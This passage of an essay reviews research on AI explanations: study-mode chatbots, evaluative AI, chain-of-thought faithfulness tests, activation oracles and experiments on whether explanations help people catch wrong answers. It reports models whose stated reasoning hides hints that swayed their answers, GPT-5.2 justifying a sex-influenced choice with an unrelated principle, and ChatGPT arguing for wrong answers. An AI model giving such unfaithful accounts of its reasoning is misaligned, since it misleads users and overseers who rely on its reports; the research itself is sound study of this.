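People who saw evidence for every price also gave better estimates of how likely each price was, and took no longer. Those who saw only the evidence for the hidden prediction often ignored it because they couldn't tell which price it supported. An explanation without an answer is therefore useful only if readers can tell which answer it supports, as they easily could with milk and carbohydrates.

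But the AI was wrong on half of these questions, which favours any design that makes people less likely to agree with it. If the rates in the table stayed the same, evidence for every price would lose its advantage over an ordinary recommendation once the AI was right about 76% of the time. This estimate counts agreeing with a right prediction or disagreeing with a wrong one as a success.

A second test, however, gave no sign that evaluative AI helped. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. He scored the estimates by squared error, so lower is better, and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. People who could open evidence for and against averaged 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people with no help and 0.173 for people who saw only the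 AI's estimate. The differences were not statistically significant, so the test doesn't show that evaluative AI did harm.

Only 63% of the people with the evaluative tool opened the evidence in every round. When they described their reasoning afterwards, they mentioned an average of 1.6 personal characteristics, such as age or education, compared with 3.1 for people who had no AI. They apparently still relied on the program for some of their reasoning, even though it gave no verdict. Miller had anticipated that people who ignore recommendations and explanations might ignore evidence too. Both experiments also tested lay people on fairly low-stakes tasks, whereas Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent, important decisions by people with time to explore the options. Neither experiment measured learning, so the claim that evaluative AI teaches is still an inference from other research.

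### A chatbot that holds back the answer

Ordinary chatbots mostly behave like Bluster. Edutopia (2026) says the standard version of ChatGPT tends to act as an "answer machine". OpenAI introduced an alternative, study mode, on 29 July 2025. The company's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes it as a way to work through problems step by step "instead of just getting an answer".

Study mode withholds the finished solution and offers questions, hints and prompts to reflect. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Study Mode for ChatGPT*, it may respond to a question with "What do you think the first step should be?" A pupil who wants to know how old Shawna's father is might have to say whose age to work out first. If the pupil says Shawna's and gets 9, the next question might be how her father's age depends on hers. OpenAI says the mode also organises information into short sections to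 make complex topics less overwhelming.

If the pupil asks outright for the answer in study mode, ChatGPT replies that working it out is a better way to learn, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025). But the pupil can turn study mode off at any point and get the answer, 45. At launch, the mode ran on custom system instructions, which are directions OpenAI gives the model alongside the user's messages. OpenAI acknowledged that this would cause some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes, and planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models later.

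The experiment with explanations alone gives study mode only indirect support. The Meal Assistant gave the whole explanation and left out the conclusion, while study mode often asks the student to supply the explanation too. That could teach more, as self-explanation often does, or it could leave a beginner stuck, as prompts to reflect often did in the trial that Fan describes. Participants in the meal experiment also had no button that revealed the answer. Only school or workplace trials that later take the chatbot away can show whether students who have such a button learn more.

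### What the extra thinking costs

Making people think takes time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 scans would add 50 minutes to a radiologist's day. In Kornowicz's experiment, people with the evaluative tool spent about 52 seconds on each estimate, while people with no help or only a recommendation spent 41.

Users may also resent having to work out the answer. People in *To Trust or to Think* rated the forcing designs as more complex than ordinary explanations. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who answered first, and then read why the AI's choice was better, felt less competent and less free to make their own decisions than people who saw the comparison before answering. They may have felt that the program was constantly correcting them. Such resentment matters more outside the laboratory, where people can switch to a program that just tells them the answer.

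The benefits also vary between people. In the experiments with explanations alone, people who enjoy demanding mental work improved by 0.388 and the others by 0.255. The people who gain least from extra thinking may be the most likely to avoid it.

Supporters reply that people are poor judges of what teaches them. *To Trust or to Think* cites research in which students liked demanding, active teaching less but learned more from it. In the exercise experiment, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned. Supporters can also accept that users shouldn't have to work out the answer in every case. Designers could require more thought from trainees than from consultants, or require it only on cases worth learning from. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using their comparisons selectively, for example when the AI is confident in its answer.

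The complaint that the tests come too soon is harder to answer. Gajos and Mamykina retested people within minutes, and Buçinca and colleagues in the same session, so these experiments don't show whether participants remembered anything a month later. Supporters can reply that the delay is a problem for every kind of explanation, and that people are unlikely to retain what they never learned. But small differences after a few minutes could easily disappear, and only a lasting benefit would justify effort that people dislike.

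The explanation may also be wrong. The Meal Assistant never made a mistake, so its explanations were safe to learn from. But in the house-price study, all the evidence for one house favoured a medium price when the right answer was high, and everyone who explained their reasoning chose medium. People who work through misleading reasons may remember the wrong lesson better than people who skim them.

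### Agreement and conflict with the other views

This view agrees with the first that reasons can teach and that professionals need to understand why answers are right, but disagrees about whether reading the reasons is enough. The evidence from meals and exercises suggests that an explanation next to an answer often teaches little, but that one addressing a likely mistake can teach more. One-sided explanations may still teach something. In the exercise experiment, people who read them scored seven points higher than those without AI, though the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

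The conflict with the accuracy view is sharper, because withholding a good answer can harm the person who needs it. In the house-price study, showing people the evidence for a prediction but hiding the prediction itself more than doubled how often they disagreed with the AI when it was right. If a model is more accurate than a junior radiologist, a patient has little reason to want its diagnosis hidden so that the radiologist can learn.

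A hospital could ask the radiologist to write down a diagnosis before seeing the model's. The patient would still benefit from both diagnoses, but the same arrangement produced no detectable learning in the second meal experiment. People learned reliably when they answered, found out whether they were right and then read why. But on a live case, it may take weeks for a biopsy or an operation to establish the right answer.

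With past cases, no patient is waiting for the answer. Trainees could diagnose old scans whose results the hospital already knows, and a language model could then explain where they went wrong. This would suit junior radiologists better than senior ones, who have less time for practice cases and learn mostly from their current patients.

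## Are the stated reasons the model's real reasons, and does a learner need them to be?

When a model shows a trainee where a diagnosis went wrong, it is explaining the answer. The trainee may also take its reasons as an account of how the model reached the diagnosis, and that account can be false. The clearest example is still Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59, which described carrying the 1, a method it had not used.

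### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the sum through the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. Features are patterns of internal activity that tend to go with something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. Some features combined "near 36" with "near 60" to produce a rough estimate of 92. The last digit came from the memorised fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Nothing in either pathway corresponds to carrying a 1.

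Other research suggests that models have their own ways of adding. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a spiral, and they propose that the models add by turning it. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition mechanism in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B that works with numbers arranged in circles.

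Lindsey and colleagues point out that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written. It had no examples of how to do the sums internally, so it developed its own methods.

A faithful account of the model's method might well have been a worse lesson for a child than the school method. Estimating the sum and then correcting the last digit works only if the estimate is within 5 of the right answer. A child who guessed 101 would wrongly settle on 105.

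Sometimes a model's stated reason does match what happened inside it. Lindsey and colleagues told the same model about a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and severe abdominal pain, and had it suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case pointed to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active inside the model, although the word had not appeared in the question. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested decreased appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

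Tracing of this kind is slow and often fails. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for about a quarter of the questions they tried, and even then saw only a fraction of the computation. According to Anthropic, it takes a few hours to understand the trace for a question only tens of words long. Most tests of faithfulness therefore look at how the model's answers change rather than at its internal computation.

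### Planting a hint

Suppose the doctor who ordered the liver scan wrote "probably a tapeworm" on the request. The model gives that diagnosis and cites the calcified wall and the smaller cysts. A researcher can test whether the note influenced the diagnosis by running the case again without the note. If the diagnosis changes, a faithful explanation should have mentioned the note.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added misleading cues to reasoning problems, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but that the models' reasoning didn't mention the cues.

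Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it discloses what influenced the answer.

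Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third that it came from a stolen answer key. The model switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs. Its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the runs that Young assessed, with rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The stolen key was acknowledged most often (79.4%), the professor's opinion less often (53.9%), and the model's supposed earlier answer least often (35.5%).

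These rates depend heavily on how researchers define an acknowledgement. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which counted any mention of the hint, gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint. Apparently the reasoning often mentioned the professor without stating that the model was following the professor's advice. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% on Young's main measure, nearly twice its earlier score. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a newer version of the model and a looser standard may all have contributed to the increase.

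For someone using a chatbot, the more important comparison is between the reasoning and the answer that follows it. Young searched both for words that referred to the hint:

| Model | Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 12 models | 87.5% | 28.6% |

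Because the large American companies hide the raw reasoning, their users mostly see the kind of text in the last column. Young thinks the models suppress what they recognised while reasoning. That may be too strong, since they were instructed to select exactly one answer, and a reply that is little more than a letter leaves out every reason. Still, a reader who sees only the answer won't learn about the hint.

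Planted hints are artificial, but models also give unfaithful reasons without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and justified it with different reasoning each time. Reasoning models did this less often.

### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

Researchers can use hints to test whether an explanation leaves something out. They can also edit the steps it includes to test whether those steps affected the answer. In the problem about Shawna's father, they might delete the step 3 × 3 = 9 and see whether the model still answers 45, or change it to 3 × 3 = 12 and see whether the answer becomes 60. If the model answers 45 either way, its answer didn't depend on that step.

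In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether one of Anthropic's models relied on its stated reasoning to answer eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they collected 100 samples of reasoning, usually three to six sentences long. They cut each sample off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and asked the model for an answer each time. Having the full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

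The difference probably comes from how much the steps improved the model's answers. It got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without them, but reasoning raised its score on the algebra questions from 28% to 43%. Larger models were less faithful on most of the tasks, perhaps because the steps helped them less. If so, the steps read best on easy questions, where they are least likely to have produced the model's answer.

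The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly multiplied these to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% partway through the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and then chose 4.67%.

A change like this shows that the model used the text, but it may only have copied from it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that cutting off the end of a model's reasoning usually had less effect than inserting a wrong final value, which models often repeated directly. An unchanged answer is ambiguous too. A model that still answers 45 when the step 3 × 3 = 9 is deleted may have done that multiplication without writing it out, in which case the deleted step was an accurate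 description.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Both kinds of test look for failures, and planted hints sway newer models less often. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how much an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers in similar cases. If a model faithfully explains why it diagnosed one patient with heart disease, a reader should be better able to predict its diagnosis for a similar patient who is ten years older.

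They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most came from real records about health, employment, income and banking, and the rest were moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two details. Five other language models predicted each model's answer to the second case, first without its explanation of the first case and then with it. As in the experiments with meals, the researchers scored the gain from the explanation as a share of the possible improvement.

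If predictions improve from 80% to 84% correct, for example, the gain is 4 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 20%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. Explanations improved predictions most for diabetes (43%) and least for moral dilemmas (6%).

Some explanations made predictions worse. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% left all five predictors wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The victims' sex had evidently affected its choice, though nothing in the explanation suggested this.

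Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one by a model from another company or family that had given the same answer:

| Models | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

The model's own explanation was better than another model's every time, which is good evidence that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But the other model's explanation still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, presumably because models trained on similar text give weight to similar facts. These explanations were useful for prediction mostly because they were sensible explanations of the answer.

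### Which reasons a reader needs

A learner needs reasons that are true of the subject, so it doesn't matter to the learner that Claude never carried a 1 when adding. A faithful explanation can even do harm. If a model misread a problem and took Shawna to be 15, an explanation that repeats the misreading is faithful, but a pupil who relies on it will learn the mistake.

Someone looking for bias needs to know the model's real reasons. A philosophy student could learn something from GPT-5.2's defence of not taking active measures, which is a respectable principle, but an engineer deciding whether to let the model steer a car needs to know that it didn't follow that principle. A rejected job applicant also needs the real reasons, because a good general reason for preferring another candidate is no help if it played no part in the decision.

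The radiologist deciding whether to trust one diagnosis only sometimes needs the model's stated reasons to be its real ones. A calcified wall on the scan supports a diagnosis of tapeworm infection however the model reached it. But the radiologist may also count the model's agreement with the referring doctor as a second opinion, and it isn't one if the model was only following the doctor's note. The model's real reasons also matter for anything the radiologist can't check, such as whether the model seriously considered other diseases. For deciding whether to trust a diagnosis, faithfulness matters less when the reader can verify more of the explanation.

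Anyone who does need faithful explanations will find it hard to compare products. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't report results systematically in its safety framework reports.

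### Does a false account teach misplaced trust?

One could object that the learner is often also the person judging the model's output. A pupil learns from a model's explanations only if they are right, so the pupil has to decide when to believe them. Someone who thinks Claude adds by carrying the 1 might expect it to be as reliable on very long sums as a careful person with a pencil, but it may be using a method that fails in quite different cases.

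There is some evidence that explanations give people false confidence about how a model behaves. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 volunteers read GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and predict its answers to follow-up questions. When the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some gave up a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's follow-up answer.

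The study is small, and it doesn't show that unfaithful explanations made the volunteers more confident than faithful ones would have. The volunteers were also predicting what GPT-4 would answer, not whether it would be right. Still, the objection seems correct, though limited. A false account of the model can mislead a learner who treats it as evidence about the model.

Learners don't necessarily need faithful explanations. A chatbot could teach the school method as a way to do the sum, without claiming to have used it, and the lesson would be the same. Most people would also struggle to judge a model's reliability from a faithful explanation. Few pupils who were told that Claude combines a rough estimate with the last digit could work out how often it gets long sums wrong, but they could read that directly from a table of test results.

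### Building explanations from the model's internals

Researchers are trying to build explanations from what happens inside the model, for people who do need its real reasons. The least ambitious approach uses input highlights to guide the written explanation, as in Sun's G-TEx and CLUE. G-TEx's explanations were more faithful on a test that adds a word to the input and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. CLUE applies the same idea to changes in the model's uncertainty.

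A model may pass such a test because its answer and explanation are consistent, even if different computations produced them. Sun also trained models to do better on particular tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness, and found that improving on one test did not reliably improve scores on others. A developer could therefore raise a faithfulness score without making the reasoning more faithful in general.

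A second approach trains a model to describe its own computations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first used existing research tools to establish facts about Llama 3.1 8B, such as which inputs activate a given feature, or whether deleting "Hint: B" from a question changes its answer. They then trained several models, including copies of Llama 3.1 8B, to state these facts. The deletion task directly addresses the problem of unacknowledged hints, because a model that does it well can report whether a hint mattered.

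The trained copy's descriptions of features scored about 76 out of 100 for similarity to the reference descriptions, while a method without this training scored 40. Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size from a different family, scored 70 after the same training, and a Llama model nearly nine times larger scored at most 74. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings. But Llama 3 8B, an older relative, scored 77, so the advantage may come from having similar internals rather than from being the same model.

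These descriptions can only be as good as the tools that supplied the reference answers. The copy also describes the original model as it was before the extra training, and that training may have changed how the copy itself works. A short label for a feature, such as "city names", falls far short of explaining why a model diagnosed a tapeworm.

The third approach translates a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between reading a question and answering it, into ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. A user could, in principle, ask such an oracle whether the model was relying on the referring doctor's note. The oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on model-auditing tests.

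Activation oracles also make things up. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among their main problems. An oracle may also reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that, which makes it hard to tell whether it has found anything more. Better training made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. An oracle's stated confidence may not help either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes research in which models' written confidence was almost unrelated to signs of correctness in their activations.

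Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for reference answers by using an autoencoder, a system that learns to compress something and then rebuild it. Here the compressed version is text that people can read. AI agents using this tool to investigate a deliberately misaligned model did better than agents using other methods, and could succeed even without seeing that model's training data. The researchers acknowledge that the explanations are imperfect. A text that allows good reconstruction could still contain false statements, as long as the rest of it carries enough information.

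All these translators are also models that nobody fully understands, so the regress that Durán and Jongsma described for heat maps of moles applies to them too. They can also miss what a user is looking for. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines blind spots, in which a concept is present in the activations but the oracle may not report it. If an oracle's output doesn't mention the referring doctor's note, the radiologist still can't rule out that the model used it.

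## Do explanations help non-experts notice wrong answers?

Most people who use a chatbot can't look inside it. Suppose the patient with the liver cyst types the doctor's notes into one, and it replies that the cyst is harmless and gives three reasons. The patient can't read a scan, so if the answer is wrong, they can only find out from the reasons. Whether they notice the error may depend on how much of the explanation they can check.

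### Checking an answer and working it out

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five maze experiments in which explanations did reduce overreliance if the maze was hard or the explanation was easy to follow.

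One proposal is that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of being wrong. Suppose an AI claims that a maze has a way out. Finding the route might take two minutes, but if the AI highlights one, following it with a finger takes ten seconds, and any place where it runs through a wall is easy to see. An explanation should therefore help when checking it takes much less effort than solving the problem. If the two take about the same effort, people may as well solve the problem themselves or just accept the answer.

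A simple version of the idea is that people check when

q × v > c

People have more reason to check an AI's answer when checking is more likely to catch a mistake, when catching one is worth more to them, and when checking takes less effort. A good explanation reduces the effort. Paying people more for correct answers makes catching a mistake worth more to them, and this also reduced overreliance in the maze experiments. When the AI is more accurate, checking is less likely to catch a mistake, so people have less reason to do it.

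*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the stronger claim that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the answer, and that faithfulness is largely irrelevant. Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed this. In the five cases where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, explanations brought no clear benefit of that kind. This split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld knew how the studies had turned out when they decided which explanations allowed checking. Newer experiments with language models are a better test of the claim.

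### Exam problems beyond the reader's reach

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, set out to study people who could follow an explanation but not verify it. They recruited high school graduates, 25 for each kind of explanation. They showed them eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents each time they were right.

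| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 45.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 46.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 49.0% |
| A post-hoc case for the answer | 74.0% | 42.0% |
| A post-hoc case for and against it | 67.7% | 53.1% |

People who saw the one-sided post-hoc explanation accepted more answers, both right and wrong, as critics of explanations would expect. Arguments on both sides worked better. They resemble the evidence for and against that Miller recommends, except that people could also see the model's answer.

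Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided format helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Summaries also led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, and the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers without changing rejection of wrong ones. They also report that reasoning and one-sided explanations increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, and lowest among those who saw both sides, at 40.9%.

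Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements. Participants rejected wrong answers about seven more times with the two-sided format than with no explanation. That difference could easily be chance, and the paper's results include no significance tests.

More surprisingly, explanations seemed to help people who had no idea how to solve the problem. They judged 46.7% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, 57.0% with a summary of the reasoning, and 58.9% with the full reasoning. They may have treated reasoning that was hard to follow as a warning sign, and it was a useful one. When they found the full reasoning unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of the answers and judged 66.7% correctly. When they found it helpful, they accepted 86.7% and judged only 55.8% correctly, so reasoning that seemed clear was poor evidence that the answer was right.

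### Predictions that good reasons can't settle

Sometimes a reader can check every reason a model gives and still not know whether its answer is right. For example, a model might predict that a 17-year-old student will pass, citing the facts that the student studies between five and ten hours a week, has never failed a class and hopes to go to university. The reader can confirm all three facts on the screen, but plenty of students like that fail.

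In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 participants judged either whether students would pass or whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the predictions, and the others also read explanations that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 judgements and learned after each one whether it was correct.

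None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy (p = 0.44), but people followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction (p = 0.03). Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at right and wrong predictions, in an unplanned analysis whose results they show only as a graph. People who saw only the prediction followed it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations made people less discerning, because they increased acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones. This happened even though participants had constant feedback, which chatbot users seldom get.

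### Links and contradictions

The factual questions that Kim and colleagues gave to 308 people had definite answers that a reader could look up. The wrong answers came with explanations because the researchers had asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, and it obliged. The experiment also tested links to sources:

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct overall |
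|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Three links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Links alone helped people both accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, and people who had them did slightly better than the 50% they would have scored by accepting everything. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the improvement in catching errors. If the acceptance and rejection rates stayed the same, though, links with an explanation would still give more correct answers than links alone once the model was right more than about 57% of the time.

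Checking the links seems to account for only part of the benefit, because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. People rejected 37.0% of wrong answers when they opened a link, 24.2% when they had links but didn't open any, and 19.5% when there were no links. Even without opening a link, some people may have drawn conclusions from the names of the sources or from the presence of links. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which a chatbot's links often aren't.

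Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes the share about half. People rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained contradictions, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident, so the questions may have differed in other ways, but spotting a contradiction takes very little effort and no outside knowledge.

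### Evidence on the same screen

If opening a link is too much trouble for most people, designers can put the evidence next to the answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people, who each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. An AI labelled each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open two evidence documents on the same screen, and they chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research.

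| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 64.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 60.5% |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 67.9% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but explanations apparently saved people some reading. Among those who had no explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had explanations.

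People in this experiment declined far more wrong answers than people in Kim and colleagues' experiment rejected. The two figures aren't comparable, because people here could choose "do more research" when they were merely unsure, and nobody had to do it. Everyone also had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much difference the evidence made.

Overall, 64% of participants opened every document, while Kim and colleagues' participants opened at least one link for only about a quarter of the answers that had links. This difference would fit the idea that effort discourages people from opening sources. But when Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and talk through what they were doing, those people opened sources 63.8% of the time, although the links were no easier to open, so the setting evidently matters as well as the effort.

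People may be unable to judge the evidence they are shown. Warren and colleagues did not include the documents' sources, and some participants put more trust in those with statistics, as though numbers were a sign of a respectable source.

### Law-school questions and visual puzzles

The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*. They gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. These questions present a short argument and ask, for example, what follows from it. All the students saw a model's answers, six of which were right, and they earned money for each question they got right. They were divided into four groups of 20:

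| What students saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The middle column is a demanding measure because students had to choose the right answer, not just reject the model's. The model's explanations improved both kinds of decision, and students who read them did better than the model's own 60%. These students still failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes. Probabilities helped little because the model was often highly confident when wrong.

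Explanations did not do this on a second task, the RAVEN visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of shapes, and the solver has to work out the pattern and pick the missing panel. In one experiment, 27 students answered a puzzle, saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heat map of the parts of the image that most affected the AI's output. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence changed little when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

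Another 100 students, in five groups of 20, solved ten puzzles each. The AI was again right on six of the ten. Students without any AI got 24.6% right, while those who saw its answer got 53.5%. Adding a written explanation brought this to 57.0%, a heat map to 55.0% and a list of the AI's probabilities to 60.5%. Students with written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, while those with probabilities corrected 37.5%.

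In the paper's first version, Cohen and colleagues called this a "persuasion paradox". They wrote that fluent explanations "systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI" without reliably improving accuracy, and make it much harder to recover from the AI's errors. They also wrote that probabilities were significantly better than explanations on the puzzles. But their overall test apparently covered six conditions, including students with no AI and a partly automated policy that they worked out afterwards from the other results. A significant difference somewhere among those six doesn't show that explanations did worse than probabilities.

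Cohen and colleagues are much more cautious in the revised version. Once students had seen the AI's answer, explanations, heat maps and probabilities did not significantly improve their puzzle results any further. The differences in how often students corrected the AI's mistakes weren't significant either. Cohen and colleagues also found no evidence that the effect of explanations depended on whether the AI was right. They now conclude that the best kind of help depends on the task.

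They suggest that a written explanation suits an argument in words, but that people have to translate it back into shapes to use it on a puzzle. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that the two tasks also differed in the model, the explanations and how informative the probabilities were. The law-school result also needs repeating, because each group had only 20 students. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo and others with the same kind of questions, in which people helped by a model that was right half the time scored 4% lower than the model alone.

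### Finding a mistake in the steps

The studies so far have mostly asked people to judge answers. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) instead tested whether the layout of a model's reasoning affects how well people find a faulty step. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and used GPT-5 to solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. They planted one mistake, such as a wrong sum or a false premise, in some of the solutions. Participants had to point to the faulty step or report that there was none.

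| Format | Planted mistake found | Mistake reported in correct reasoning | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| The majority answer from several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller questions | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A general template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

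Plain steps did best on both measures, although slightly more people preferred a plan followed by its execution. For the problem about Shawna's father, the model would first state that it was going to find Shawna's age and multiply it by five, which makes the explanation longer without giving the reader anything more to check.

Each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study, so every percentage is based on a few dozen judgements at most. Lim and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences. The participants also knew they were looking for mistakes, while someone who asks a chatbot a question at home usually isn't, so 95.5% is best read as how well people can do when they are trying to find mistakes.

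### Fluency and length

People who aren't looking for errors may judge an explanation by how it reads. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how well each response justified its answer. Responses with explanations but no links averaged 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations for wrong answers also raised participants' confidence and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%, even though another question might have helped.

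Kim and colleagues cite psychological research that may explain this. People tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations, and they rely most on superficial signs of quality, such as fluency, when they lack time or knowledge. Developers also train chatbots partly on people's preferences between responses, so if people prefer long, fluent answers, this training will produce them whether or not they are correct.

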